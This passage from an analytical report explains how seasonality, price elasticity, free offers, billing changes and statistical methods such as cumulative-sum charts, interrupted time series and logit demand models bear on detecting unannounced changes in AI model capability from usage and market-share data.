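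Neither assumption is safe for AI. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that programming ranked much higher among Copilot topics in January 2025 than in September, probably in part because less technical users had joined. Growth was also uneven on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, where daily requests rose through mid-2025, peaked around late summer and autumn, and then declined. This pattern could be seasonal, or it could be due to customers arriving and leaving. The median answer also shrank over the year from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, so a seasonal pattern estimated from requests would differ from one estimated from tokens.

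People have disagreed about how to estimate this baseline since ChatGPT's use dipped in the summer of 2023. The AI researcher François Chollet told Fortune (2023) that seasonal dips happen only to fully mature apps, because rapid adoption otherwise outweighs them. On that view, even a seasonal dip was evidence that the boom had ended. Traffic was rising again by mid-September, which is consistent with a dip caused by school holidays, but ChatGPT had launched only the previous November, so there was no earlier summer to compare.

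In 2025, journalists found what looked like the same pattern in OpenRouter's data. Futurism reported that use of OpenAI's models there fell from an average of 79.6 billion tokens a day in May to 36.7 billion in June, and attributed the fall to students leaving ChatGPT for the summer. TechRadar linked a rebound to 78.3 billion on September 18 to the return to school. But OpenRouter's data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly. The rebound also coincided with growing use of one model, GPT-4.1 mini. One or two large apps switching models could have caused both the fall and the rebound.

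An analyst who accepted the school explanation would build a fall of more than half into the baseline for every June. If OpenAI's models deteriorated one June and developers left, the drop would look normal. Several years of data or a comparison between countries would give a safer estimate of the size of a seasonal effect. Australian schools are open for most of June, for example, so a fall confined to American users would be better evidence of a school effect than a fall everywhere.

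### How strongly usage responds to price

At an elasticity of 1, a one percent price cut increases usage by about one percent and leaves revenue roughly unchanged. A price cut raises revenue if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. The elasticity is hard to estimate because better models tend to cost more and attract more use, so a simple comparison of prices and usage makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

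Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing companies that host the same open model at different prices. Each of their 32,539 observations is the number of tokens one provider processed with one model on one day. They also adjust for speed, delay and the maximum length of text each provider accepts. The estimated elasticity is 0.55 without adjusting for the model, and 1.08 when they compare only providers of the same model.

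A cheap provider might also be better in some way the data do not record. Demirer and colleagues therefore also adjust, in their preferred version, for each provider's usual level of business in each model and for the model's popularity that day. The estimate then depends on how a provider's business changes when its price moves relative to its rivals' prices. The result is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22.

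This is a poor guide to the whole market, because much of what one provider gains comes from another. Say two companies host the same model and each processes 50 billion tokens a day. One cuts its price by 10 percent and its usage rises to 56 billion, while the other's falls to 45 billion. The first company's elasticity is about 1.1. But total usage has risen by only 1 percent while the average price has fallen by about 5 percent, so the elasticity for the model as a whole is about 0.2. Demirer and colleagues say that market-wide elasticity is substantially smaller than their estimates, but they do not measure it. They also note that OpenRouter's software often chooses the provider for the customer, partly on price, so some of the response they measured comes from routing rules rather than customers' decisions.

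The elasticity estimate of 1.11 does not cover closed models such as GPT or Claude, which sell at nearly the same price everywhere. A customer can leave a closed model for a rival but can't find a cheaper host for it, so its elasticity is probably lower. It is also hard to estimate, because closed models rarely change price. Weighted by usage, they did so in only 0.9 percent of weeks, compared with 10.5 percent for open models. But the analyst needs an elasticity only when the price changes.

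Aubakirova and colleagues report a far lower figure. Across the models on OpenRouter, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. They conclude that demand is relatively inelastic, but they compared different models without adjusting for quality. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash and still had somewhat more usage, presumably because customers thought it was better for their work. This is good evidence that a low price alone does not make a model popular, but we can learn little from it about how usage would change if Anthropic cut the price of Claude.

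The two studies therefore do not contradict each other, but neither measures how usage responds to a price cut on one closed model, which is what an analyst most needs to know. Demirer and colleagues expect a larger response in the long run, because firms need time to decide how to use AI. If so, usage would keep climbing for months after a price cut, as it might if the model had improved without an announcement.

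### One price cut, several possible conclusions

Suppose a provider cuts a model's price by 20 percent and usage then rises from 100 to 150. Over the same period, the existing trend would have added 3 percent and seasonal variation 5 percent. The natural log of usage rose by 0.405. Subtracting 0.030 for the trend and 0.049 for seasonal variation leaves 0.327 unexplained.

The price cut explains $\varepsilon \times 0.223$ of it, because the logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223. The rest is the residual:

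| Assumed elasticity | Expected usage | Log residual | Observed usage against the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 109.6 | 0.31 | 37% above |
| 0.5 | 120.9 | 0.22 | 24% above |
| 1.1 | 138.2 | 0.08 | 9% above |
| 1.5 | 151.1 | −0.01 | 1% below |

An elasticity of 0.5 leaves a large anomaly that a better model might explain, while an elasticity of 1.5 leaves none. Even if the analyst accepts the estimate of 1.11 for this model, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 1.54. Across that range, observed usage is anywhere from 19 percent above the path expected without a capability change to 2 percent below it.

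Using revenue instead of usage doesn't help, because both calculations depend on the same uncertain elasticity, $\varepsilon$. Revenue is price times quantity, so the coefficient on log price in a revenue regression is $1-\varepsilon$. In the example, revenue rises from 100 to 120. With an elasticity of 1.1, the analyst would have expected 110.6, so revenue is also 9 percent above the expected level.

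Larger price cuts make expected usage much harder to estimate. After a cut of 80 percent, like the one OpenAI made to GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026, expected usage would be 2.2 times as high with an elasticity of 0.5 and 11 times as high with 1.5. A range that wide would hide the effect of any plausible improvement to the model. After any price change, an analyst should report the residual as a range across plausible elasticities. If that range includes zero, the usage data alone are no reason to suspect a capability change.

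### Free offers

A regression on the logarithm of price can't include a period when the model is free, because zero has no logarithm. The analyst has to give that period its own coefficient, which will combine the effect of the price with that of any publicity around the offer.

The best-documented case is Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI launched in late August 2025 and made free in several coding apps. Kilo Code's *A wild week* reports that the model quickly took 66 percent of usage in Kilo's coding app, and that the app set a single-app record on OpenRouter of 88 billion tokens in a day. Usage of rival models seemed to fall. According to Kilo Code's *How xAI's Grok Code Fast Could Shatter the OpenAI-Anthropic Duopoly*, Claude Sonnet 4's share of programming on OpenRouter dropped from almost 50 percent to less than 17 percent.

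Yet Demirer and colleagues found that the number of tokens Claude Sonnet 4 processed stayed on its earlier trend. Most of Grok's usage was therefore probably new, and Claude's share fell because the total had grown. Anyone tracking only shares might have suspected that Claude had got worse, so an expected path should predict tokens rather than shares.

The end of a free offer can look like a drop in a model's capability. Kilo Code said its users were putting more than 700 billion tokens a month through the free model. In its survey of 1,282 of them, 71 percent said they would continue once they had to pay. OpenRouter's *xAI* listing gives the paid price as $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. If the other 29 percent left, and their usage had been average, usage would fall by 29 percent with no change in the model. The real fall could be larger, since the heaviest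 users would face the biggest new bills and some people who said they would stay might leave.

A shift in the mix of tasks can reveal a free offer that the analyst has missed. Programming often made up more than 80 percent of xAI's usage on OpenRouter. In late November 2025, the shares of technology, roleplay and academic work suddenly rose. Aubakirova and colleagues connect this to xAI's model becoming free in some consumer apps, which probably brought in many non-developers.

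### Capacity limits, defaults and new sales channels

When customers want more than a provider can supply, usage data measure the supply limit rather than demand. Suppose customers want 130 units of a model but the provider can supply only 100. If the model improves and they now want 150, recorded usage stays at 100. When the provider later adds servers and can supply 200, usage jumps to 150. An analyst would date the improvement to the day the servers were added and attribute the whole 50-unit increase to it, even though customers already wanted 30 of those units before the model improved.

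In March 2025, Google released a free experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with tight rate limits, and Fradkin notes that developers couldn't use it fully. A version without those limits followed about ten days later, so growth in usage from the first version to the second is weak evidence of how good the model was. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. Willison reports that Anthropic said the deal would let it raise usage limits for Claude Code and its API. Any rise in Claude usage that month could have come from the higher limits.

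Customers also set their own limits on usage. Uber's chief technology officer said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly on Claude Code. If a company responds to overspending by rationing its staff's access, the model's popularity has caused usage to fall. Budgets also follow financial years. Microsoft began cancelling Claude Code licences shortly before its financial year ended on June 30, and sources told a reporter at The Verge that money was part of the reason.

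Usage can also change because software chooses a model for people. On March 4, 2026, GitHub added Grok Code Fast 1 to the models that its free coding assistant can select automatically (*Grok Code Fast 1 is now available in Copilot Free*, 2026). From then on, people could be using the model without having heard of it. GitHub did not say how often the assistant would select it, so an analyst would know when the change happened but would have to estimate its effect on usage from the data.

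A new sales channel can draw existing customers from other channels as well as bring in new ones. Microsoft's Azure began selling Anthropic's models in the second half of 2025. If a company moved its Claude work from Anthropic's own API to Azure, usage would fall on the API and rise on Azure, and an analyst who could see only one of them might mistake the move for a change in the model. Even the combined total would rise if Azure brought in customers who had not bought Claude before, even if the model had not changed.

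### From seats to metered billing

Between late 2025 and spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI changed how they charge many of their largest customers. Anthropic's enterprise plan had included enough usage for a typical workday in the price of each seat. Anthropic then began charging $20 per seat per month plus API prices for all usage.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees on a flat plan at $100 each, or $100,000 a month. Under the new plan, it pays $20,000 for the seats, plus the price of the tokens it uses. If each employee uses $300 worth of tokens, the total bill is $320,000, more than three times as much for the same work. Extra requests used to cost the firm nothing, so it now has a reason to economise. If it halves its usage, it pays $170,000. Usage has fallen by 50 percent and the provider's revenue from the firm has risen by 70 percent, although the model is the same.

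The timing of Anthropic's change makes it hard to include in an expected path. Willison could not find an exact date, but The Information reported in April 2026 that a company spokesperson said it had happened the previous November. Existing customers moved to the new terms only when they renewed their contracts, which typically last a year. If renewals fall evenly through the year, about a twelfth of customers switch each month. Revenue from them would then grow unusually fast for a year and slow down abruptly, without a single jump. The event variable for this change should therefore rise by a twelfth each month from November 2025, although outsiders did not learn that date until about five months later.

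OpenAI switched its coding agent, Codex, from per-message to per-token billing on April 2, 2026, for most plans and new enterprise customers, and on April 23 for existing enterprise customers. It also released GPT-5.5 on April 23, at twice the API price of GPT-5.4. Existing enterprise customers therefore got a new billing method, a higher price and a more capable model at once, so a regression on their total spending can't separate the three effects. API customers got the new model at about the same time but had always paid by the token, so comparing the two groups could isolate the effect of the billing change. Outsiders can track some API customers through OpenRouter, but they would need OpenAI's records to track the enterprise customers.

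## Testing whether a departure from the expected path is real

Usage is never exactly on the expected path, so an analyst needs a rule for deciding when a residual is too large, or has lasted too long, to be chance. A cumulative-sum chart suits continuous monitoring, when the analyst doesn't know whether or when a model will change. If something outside the data suggests a date, such as a wave of complaints on a forum, the analyst can use an interrupted time series analysis to test for a break at that date. If other models were affected by the same holidays and market growth but not by the suspected change, their usage can serve as a control series.

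### Adding up small departures

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum chart in 1954 for small changes that last. The analyst first divides each residual by the standard deviation of residuals in normal periods. This gives a standardised residual $z_t$, so that $z_t = 1$ means usage was one standard deviation above the path. The chart keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

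The running total $S_t$ starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold $h$. Subtracting the allowance $k$ each period pulls the total back towards zero as long as nothing has changed. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the best $k$ as half the shift the analyst wants to detect, so $k = 0.5$ is right for a lasting shift of one standard deviation. A higher $h$ produces fewer false alarms but slower detection.

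Here are seven periods with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$:

| Period | $z_t$ | $z_t - k$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.3 |

The alarm comes in period 7. None of the residuals reaches 2 standard deviations, so someone judging each period separately would probably have dismissed them all. The total was last at zero in period 1, so the estimated start of the change is period 2. From then on, the residuals average 1.4 standard deviations. This average probably overestimates the shift, because the total tends to cross the threshold when chance is pushing it up.

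To catch declines, the analyst runs a second chart with the sign of $z_t$ reversed. With these settings, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 465 periods before the pair of charts produces a false alarm, so the upward chart alone would take about 930. That is 18 years of weekly data, or two and a half years of daily data. The same source compares the average delay in detecting a real shift with that of a simpler rule, which raises an alarm whenever one residual is more than three standard deviations from the path:

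| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Periods to alarm, cumulative sum | Periods to alarm, single-residual rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The single-residual rule is faster than the cumulative-sum chart only for very large shifts, and many analysts run both. Suppose a model's weekly usage typically strays 10 percent from its expected path. The cumulative-sum chart would take about ten weeks to detect a hidden improvement that raised usage by 10 percent. It would take about nine months to detect one that raised usage by 5 percent, and by then the provider may well have replaced the model.

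Experience in public health is similar. *Detection of influenza-like illness aberrations by directly monitoring Pearson residuals* tested cumulative-sum charts on simulated epidemics. Charts of regression residuals detected epidemics better than charts of the original counts, except for weak epidemics, which the charts were very likely to miss.

### Watching fifty series at once

An analyst who follows fifty models with one upward chart each should expect a false alarm about every 19 weeks (930 weeks per chart divided by 50), or nearly three a year. Adding a downward chart for each model shortens the interval to about nine weeks. If the upward charts' errors are independent, the chance of a year without a false alarm from them is about 6 percent. Many of the fifty series share a platform and its customers, however, so false alarms will come in clusters.

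The remedy is a higher threshold. Bourazas gives an approximation, due to the statistician David Siegmund, for the average number of periods to a false alarm on one chart:

$$\text{ARL}_0 \approx \frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)} - 2k(h+1.166) - 1}{2k^2}$$

Restoring the rate of one false alarm in about 930 weeks across all fifty models means limiting each chart to one in about 46,500 weeks, which requires $h \approx 8.9$. Replacing $k$ with $k - \delta$ in the same formula gives the delay in detecting a real shift of $\delta$ standard deviations. For a shift of one standard deviation, watching fifty models instead of one increases the delay from about 10 weeks to about 18.

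### Correlated residuals and revised data

All these figures assume that each week's residual is independent of the last. Usage data constantly violate this assumption. A large customer who arrives in March is usually still there in April, so a week above the path tends to follow another (autocorrelation). Bourazas shows that a chart with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 3.5$, which should produce a false alarm every 200 periods, produces one every 38 if the correlation between neighbouring residuals is 0.5.

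The standard remedy is to predict each residual from the one before and chart the prediction error. If successive residuals have a correlation of 0.5, the analyst charts $u_t - 0.5u_{t-1}$, divided by its standard deviation, instead of $u_t$. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a more general version for monitoring AI systems, in which the analyst looks for a change in how each observation depends on earlier ones.

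The correction restores the false-alarm rate but slows detection, because after the first week of a lasting shift it removes half of the shift as carry-over from the week before. A shift of one standard deviation in the original residuals becomes 0.58 standard deviations in the corrected ones, and by Siegmund's approximation the delay at $h = 5$ grows from 10 weeks to about 28.

Revisions can create or remove an alarm without any new usage, because $S_t$ carries the past forward. If revisions lowered each of the last six residuals in the worked example by 0.3, the total in period 7 would be 3.5 and there would be no alarm. Ramp has revised its past figures, and capability scores change too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an update on November 4, 2026 that moved the ECI to a new statistical method, so scores downloaded before and after that date do not belong in one series. The analyst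 should run the chart on the figures as first published and again on the revised ones, and be suspicious of an alarm that appears in only one of the two runs.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a model changes in 5 percent of weeks, and a detector catches 60 percent of those changes but also raises an alarm in 10 percent of the weeks without a change. In 1,000 weeks there are 50 changes, of which the detector catches 30. The other 950 weeks produce 95 false alarms. Of the 125 alarms, 30, or 24 percent, are real.

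The alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of a change from 5 to 24 percent. Improving the detector's ability to catch changes would help little, because even if it caught every one, only 34 percent of alarms would be real. Cutting false alarms from 10 percent of weeks to 1 percent, with detection still at 60 percent, would make 76 percent of alarms real. A second alarm from an equally good source would raise the probability of a change from 24 to about 65 percent, provided the two sources' errors were unrelated. Two usage series that both react to the same price cut do not meet that condition.

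Five percent may be too high. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, which is under 2 percent of weeks. At that rate, only about 9 percent of the detector's alarms would be real. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers had no confirmed changes to check their results against, so they set a very strict threshold (12 standard deviations above the recent average) and must have missed smaller changes. When they asked some of the providers, two replied that they couldn't share details and two did not answer. The true rate could also be lower, because the study counted anything that systematically altered the output, including new hardware, and most such changes would never affect what customers buy.

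A false-alarm rate of 10 percent is consistent with a chart designed to give one false alarm in 930 weeks, because the 930 weeks allow only for random noise around a correctly estimated path. A new customer or an app that switches its default model will also set off the chart, and those alarms are false for someone looking for capability changes. A small error in the trend will set it off too. If usage grows by 3.2 percent a week and the analyst assumed 3.0, it will be about 5 percent above the path after six months and will keep moving away from it until the alarm sounds.

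Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, tested 21 alarm methods on simulated weekly counts of disease cases, with outbreaks in 6.2 percent of weeks. They used default or recommended settings where these existed. In series without a current outbreak, the basic cumulative-sum chart was in alarm during 44 percent of weeks, although in theory its settings should have given a false alarm once in several hundred weeks. Only 9.5 percent of its alarms were correct. The simulated counts had trends, seasons and extra variation, which probably explains much of the difference between the expected and observed false alarm rates. The method with the highest share of correct alarms, a seasonal regression, was right 68 percent of the time but missed more than half of the outbreaks.

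### Testing a suspected date

An interrupted time series compares data from before and after a known date. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, illustrate it with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on January 10, 2005. They used 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute heart problems. Admissions fell by about 11 percent after the ban, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 16 percent after adjusting for seasons and extra variation.

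For usage, the regression on log tokens is

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 (T - T_0) X_t + e_t$$

where $T$ counts weeks from the start of the data, $T_0$ is the suspected date, and $X_t$ is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the old growth rate, $\beta_2$ is the jump at the suspected date and $\beta_3$ is the change in growth afterwards. Seasonal and price terms go in as they did for the expected path.

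The 2016 tutorial printed the last term as $\beta_3 T X_t$, which Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) corrected in a corrigendum. Suppose log usage jumps by 0.10 in week 50 and its weekly growth rises by 0.01. The corrected equation gives $\beta_2 = 0.10$. The old one gives $\beta_2 = -0.40$, because its $\beta_2$ is the gap between the new and old lines at week 0. An analyst using the old equation could mistake a jump of about a tenth for a fall of a third.

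Lopez Bernal and colleagues say the analyst should decide before looking at the results whether to expect a jump, a change of slope, or both, and after what delay. Someone who tries every shape and keeps the one that fits best is likely to find an effect in noise. A bug fix that reaches everyone overnight should produce a jump, while a better model that people gradually find new uses for would change the slope, possibly after some weeks.

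The date being tested also has to come from outside the series. If a cumulative-sum chart raises an alarm in week 7 and an analyst then tests the same data for a jump in week 2, the test will very likely find one, because the chart flagged that stretch for its high usage. Separate tests for a break at an unknown date use a higher threshold to allow for the search over dates. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts these tests among the major advances in this area of statistics.

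Even if the date is correct, another event in the same week, such as a price cut, could have caused the break. The method also needs enough data on both sides of the date, so Google's API total, with four values a year, would be close to useless. And if the data provider changed how it records usage around the suspected date, the resulting break will look like an effect of the model in the regression.

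### Comparing with models that did not change

A control series helps separate a change specific to one model from events that affect the whole market. Suppose a model's usage rises from 100 to 130 around the suspected date, while the combined usage of several unaffected models rises from 200 to 240. The ratio between them rises from 0.50 to 0.54, so the model's usage is about 8 percent higher than it would have been if it had grown in line with the others.

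*Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues at Google, 2015) describes a well-known tool for this. The tool weights each candidate control series by how well it predicted the target series before the event, then uses the controls' later values to estimate what the target would have done without the event. The estimate becomes less certain the further it runs past the event. In the paper's simulated example, the effect was real but faded, and after about five months the interval for its cumulative size included zero.

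The method works only if the event does not affect the controls, and with AI models it often does. Suppose two rival models each have usage of 100, and one improves and takes 10 from the other. Its usage has risen 10 percent, but using the rival as the control (110 against 90) makes the rise look like 22 percent. Spillover can also hide an effect. Brodersen and colleagues give the example of an American advertising campaign that also reaches Canadians, so using Canada as the control makes the campaign look less effective than it was.

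Menchetti and Bojinov (2020), in *Estimating the effectiveness of permanent price reductions for competing products*, studied an Italian supermarket chain that permanently cut the price of its own-brand cookies, each of which had a close competitor on the shelf. When they modelled each cookie together with its competitor, they found only a minor, short-lived rise in own-brand sales. An aggregated analysis that ignored the links between products wrongly concluded that the price cut had raised sales. Menchetti and Bojinov suggest wine as a control, since its sales also rise on the shop's busy days but people don't buy it as a substitute for cookies.

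A good control series for a coding model is hard to find. Another coding model shares its users and seasonal patterns, but those users will switch when one model improves, so the control changes too. A model used mainly for roleplay loses few customers to a coding model, but it may follow a different trend. The analyst can at least check whether a candidate control also breaks from its own trend at the suspected date, and drop it if so.

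Researchers also disagree about how to use a control once they have one. In *Are We in Control?*, Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026) compared several methods on simulated series with a known effect. One of the most reliable was to take the difference between the two series and test it for a jump. For log usage, that difference is the log of the ratio between the two usage levels. Including the control as another predictor in the regression gave estimates that were off by about half the true effect, even when both series had the same underlying trend and well-behaved errors. Brodersen and colleagues also use controls as predictors, but in a more flexible model that Manca and colleagues did not test, so the result is a reason to be cautious about that model but does not refute it. An analyst could try both approaches and distrust a finding that depends on which one they choose.

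Diverging trends are a harder problem, because the analyst may not notice them. In the noisier simulations of Manca and colleagues, a test for different trends in the two series detected them only about a quarter of the time with 24 data points, and about two thirds of the time with 312. They recommend letting the difference between the series follow a smooth curve over time instead of assuming it stays constant. Strong autocorrelation remained a problem for this method, whose 95 percent confidence intervals then contained the true effect only 81 to 87 percent of the time.

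### A jump or a faster trend

A jump in usage and a change in its slope can look the same for weeks but lead to very different forecasts. If usage starts gaining an extra 1 percent a week relative to its old path, it averages 5.5 percent above that path over the first ten weeks. With weekly noise of 10 percent, nobody could distinguish this from a single jump of 5.5 percent. Over the next ten weeks, usage averages 15.5 percent above the old path, whereas a single jump would have left it at 5.5 percent. An analyst can therefore tell the two apart by comparing how well each predicts data not used to fit it.

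Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for such a departure in capability itself. It used four measures: the ECI; an index of mathematics benchmarks; an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks; and the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. One, the "reasoning split", drew separate straight lines for models that generate reasoning tokens and models that do not, so the trend could both jump and change slope between the two groups.

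Epoch AI fitted every curve to a few early data points and measured how badly each predicted the later ones. It then added one data point at a time, refitting the curves and repeating the comparison until the data ran out. It chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their error over the next six months. It also checked whether leaving out any single model, or any tenth of the daily data, would change which curve predicted best.

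The reasoning split predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, though there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The evidence for some acceleration is strong, but several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI did not commit to a growth rate. The three measures that showed acceleration are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically and companies have trained their models hardest.

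Dating the change was less successful. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the break in the ECI to April 2024, after which growth was 90 percent faster, and the break in METR's time horizon to October 2024, after which growth was 40 percent faster. If the rise of reasoning models caused both breaks, estimates from two direct measures of capability put the same change six months apart. Usage data, which also respond to prices and habits, will not date a gradual change any better.

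For usage, the candidate curves would be no change, a jump, a change of slope, or both, each fitted to the log of usage with the known causes included. Epoch AI knew which models were reasoning models, but an analyst looking for a hidden change also has to estimate the break date, which makes it easier to fit noise. One of Epoch AI's eight curves, a line with at most one bend at a date the software chose, is closer to the analyst's situation. The test also needs many observations. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. That looks like a steepening slope, but three growth rates are too few to both fit competing curves and test them.

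## Inferring model quality from market shares and prices

When usage rises after a price cut, some new customers came for the lower price, and others may have come because the model improved. Economists face the same problem with cars and breakfast cereals, whose makers often change price and quality together. They estimate a product's quality from how many people buy it at its price. Forecasters also look for signs of capability in prices themselves, including the rents companies pay for AI chips.

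### Working backwards from market share

If two models have the same price and the same published features but one has twice as many customers, those customers probably value something about it that isn't in the data. In *Estimating Discrete-Choice Models of Product Differentiation*, Berry (1994) turned this idea into a calculation that needs only prices, features and market shares.

It starts from a simple account of how people choose. Model $j$ is worth $\delta_j$ to customers on average, plus or minus a random amount that differs between customers, and each customer picks the option worth most to them. Under a standard assumption about the random amounts, the share of customers who pick model $j$ is

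$$s_j = \frac{e^{\delta_j}}{1 + \sum_k e^{\delta_k}}$$

The 1 in the denominator represents the outside option, which is to use none of the models in the data. Dividing $s_j$ by the outside option's share, $s_0$, leaves $e^{\delta_j}$, so $\delta_j = \ln s_j - \ln s_0$. An analyst can therefore work out a model's average value from two market shares. Splitting that value into its sources gives the logit equation:

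$$\ln s_j - \ln s_0 = b x_j - a p_j + q_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the model's public features, such as the maximum length of text it accepts, and $b$ measures how much customers care about them. The price is $p_j$, and $a$ measures how much a higher price deters customers. Everything else that makes the model attractive is $q_j$, which economists call unobserved quality. If a provider improves a model without announcing it, the gain should appear in $q_j$.

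Suppose a model's share rises from 10 to 14 percent after its price falls from $15 to $12 per million output tokens. The outside option's share falls from 40 to 38 percent, $a$ is 0.08 and the published features stay the same. The left side of the equation then changes by

$$\ln\frac{0.14}{0.10} - \ln\frac{0.38}{0.40} = 0.336 + 0.051 \approx 0.39$$

The $3 price cut accounts for 0.08 × 3 = 0.24, which leaves 0.15 for unobserved quality. Dividing 0.15 by $a$ converts it to dollars and shows that customers value the improvement about as much as a further price cut of just under $2.

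The split between price and quality depends heavily on $a$. If $a$ were 0.04, price would explain only 0.12 of the change, leaving 0.27 for quality. If $a$ were 0.13, price would explain the entire change.

Estimating $a$ is difficult for the same reason as estimating price elasticity: better products tend to cost more. The lecture notes *Discrete-Choice Models of Demand* describe a study of CAT scanners which seemed to show that buyers preferred to pay more, probably because the expensive machines were better in ways the data did not record. Berry's method lets analysts use only the price variation that is unrelated to the product's own unobserved quality. For example, a carmaker may have to charge less because a rival sells a similar car, but the rival's features do not change how much drivers like the carmaker's own car.

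There is hardly any usable price variation for AI models. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) applied this approach to 53 models over 27 weeks. Only about 0.02 percent of the variation in price came from individual models changing price over time, and the rest came from differences between models. Lisk therefore combined the models into 20 groups, such as one company's flagships, whose average prices moved more. But a group's average price also falls when customers switch to a cheaper model within it, so the results do not describe any single model. Someone studying one closed model will usually have to take a value of $a$ from elsewhere and report a range.

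### Choosing the outside option

The example took the outside option's share as given, but nobody knows how many people considered a model on OpenRouter and then used something else. Lisk assumed that the whole market was twice the size of OpenRouter's usage, so the outside share was 50 percent every week. Assuming 1.5 times instead raised the estimated price elasticity from 0.78 to 1.10. At three times, higher prices appeared to increase sales, which doesn't make economic sense.

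Fixing the outside share also hides progress that all models make together. Weekly usage in Lisk's data tripled, from 3.23 trillion to 9.89 trillion tokens, while the outside share stayed at 50 percent by assumption. If every model had improved equally and attracted new customers, their shares would have stayed the same and the equation would have shown no gain in quality. This matters little for Lisk's question of how models compete with one another, but an analyst looking for a general rise in capability needs a measure of the whole market that does not come from the same usage data.

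A new product can also make an unchanged one look worse. Suppose a company offers an exact copy of its model under a second name and its customers split evenly between the two. The original's share falls from 20 to 10 percent, while the outside share stays at 40. The equation then gives a 0.69 fall in the original's quality. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after the example of a city that adds blue buses identical to its red ones.

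The usual remedy, the nested logit, puts close substitutes in the same group. Lisk grouped models as open or closed. A change in one model's price affected demand for others in its group about 15 times as much as demand for models in the other group. But two versions of Claude are much closer substitutes than Claude and GPT, and the closed group contains both Claude and GPT models, so some of the error would remain.

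### Speed, marketing and defaults

Unobserved quality is anything that affects demand and that the analyst has not measured. *A Practitioner's Guide to Estimation of Random-Coefficients Logit Models of Demand* (Nevo, 2000) gives promotion, brand and shocks to demand as examples. If an AI provider adds servers and its model answers faster, developers may send the model more requests even though it is no more capable. The analyst can add speed to the measured features, since OpenRouter publishes it, but advertising is harder to measure. Default placement is a particular problem because the equation assumes that customers compared the options and chose one.

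Many buyers also don't know all their options. Goeree found that in the personal computer industry, standard models, which assume buyers know every product, make demand look too sensitive to price. An analyst who makes this assumption sets $a$ too high and, after a price cut, attributes too much of the new usage to price and too little to quality.

The price in the data may also differ from the price customers paid. *GPT-5.6 Sol is now 50% off a lower price* (Zheng, 2026) announced that Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to many models, would sell OpenAI's flagship at half its list price until September 18. Customers paid $10 per million output tokens while the list price was $20. When such an offer ends, the price paid doubles but the list price does not change. With $a$ at 0.08, the $10 increase would lower the left side of the equation by 0.80, and an analyst using list prices would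 attribute the whole drop to lower quality.

Blind comparisons remove some of these influences. On LMArena, a public evaluation site, people type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, so brand and default placement can't affect the vote. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used these votes to estimate how much consumers gained from the models that became available between July 2024 and July 2025. For the average user, 61 percent of the gain came from intelligence, which Caoui measured by benchmark scores, reasoning ability and the length of text a model can handle. The rest came from qualities such as tone, readability and formatting.

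Even with brand and placement excluded, well over a third of what users valued was something other than capability. Intelligence accounted for 71 percent of the gain in coding but only a little over half in practical guidance, so changes in unobserved quality are better evidence of capability when they come from coding than from general chat. Users also liked reasoning models less than their benchmark scores would predict, which Caoui attributes to slow answers.

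### Where a new model's users come from

Analysts can use announced releases to see how usage responds to a model they know is better. Demirer and colleagues tracked six successful models on OpenRouter and compared each with the five models that were most popular when it launched, from 20 days before the launch to 20 days after.

New Claude Sonnet models mainly displaced older ones. While Claude 3.7 Sonnet was replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Claude 4 Sonnet later replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same way, although many customers stayed with the older model. On Azure, the share of firms using the two leading models also fell as soon as GPT-4o arrived in May 2024.

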